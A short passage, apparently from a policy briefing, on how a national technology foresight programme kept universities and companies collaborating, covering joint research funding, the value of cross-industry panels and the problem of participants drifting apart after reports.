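Another option is to fund joint research. LINK was bringing universities and companies together before the foresight programme existed, and its projects gave the partners a reason to keep collaborating. Such schemes cost far more than workshops, but most of the money goes to research. POST also suggested smaller measures, such as grants for industrial research associations to explain the panels' findings to their sectors.

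A national exercise has some advantages over trade bodies and conferences. Trade bodies mostly connect people within one industry, but in the national exercise companies could follow panels outside their own business and look for technologies to borrow, which some found particularly useful. Academics also told Dunleavy and colleagues that the chief scientific adviser's backing made it easier to reach senior officials, which an ordinary conference would be unlikely to do.

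The third cycle kept both advantages without 15 panels or a survey of thousands. Its weakness was that people often drifted apart once the report was out. The academics Dunleavy and colleagues interviewed generally wanted much more of each project's budget to go to follow-on research, which would give participants something to do together.
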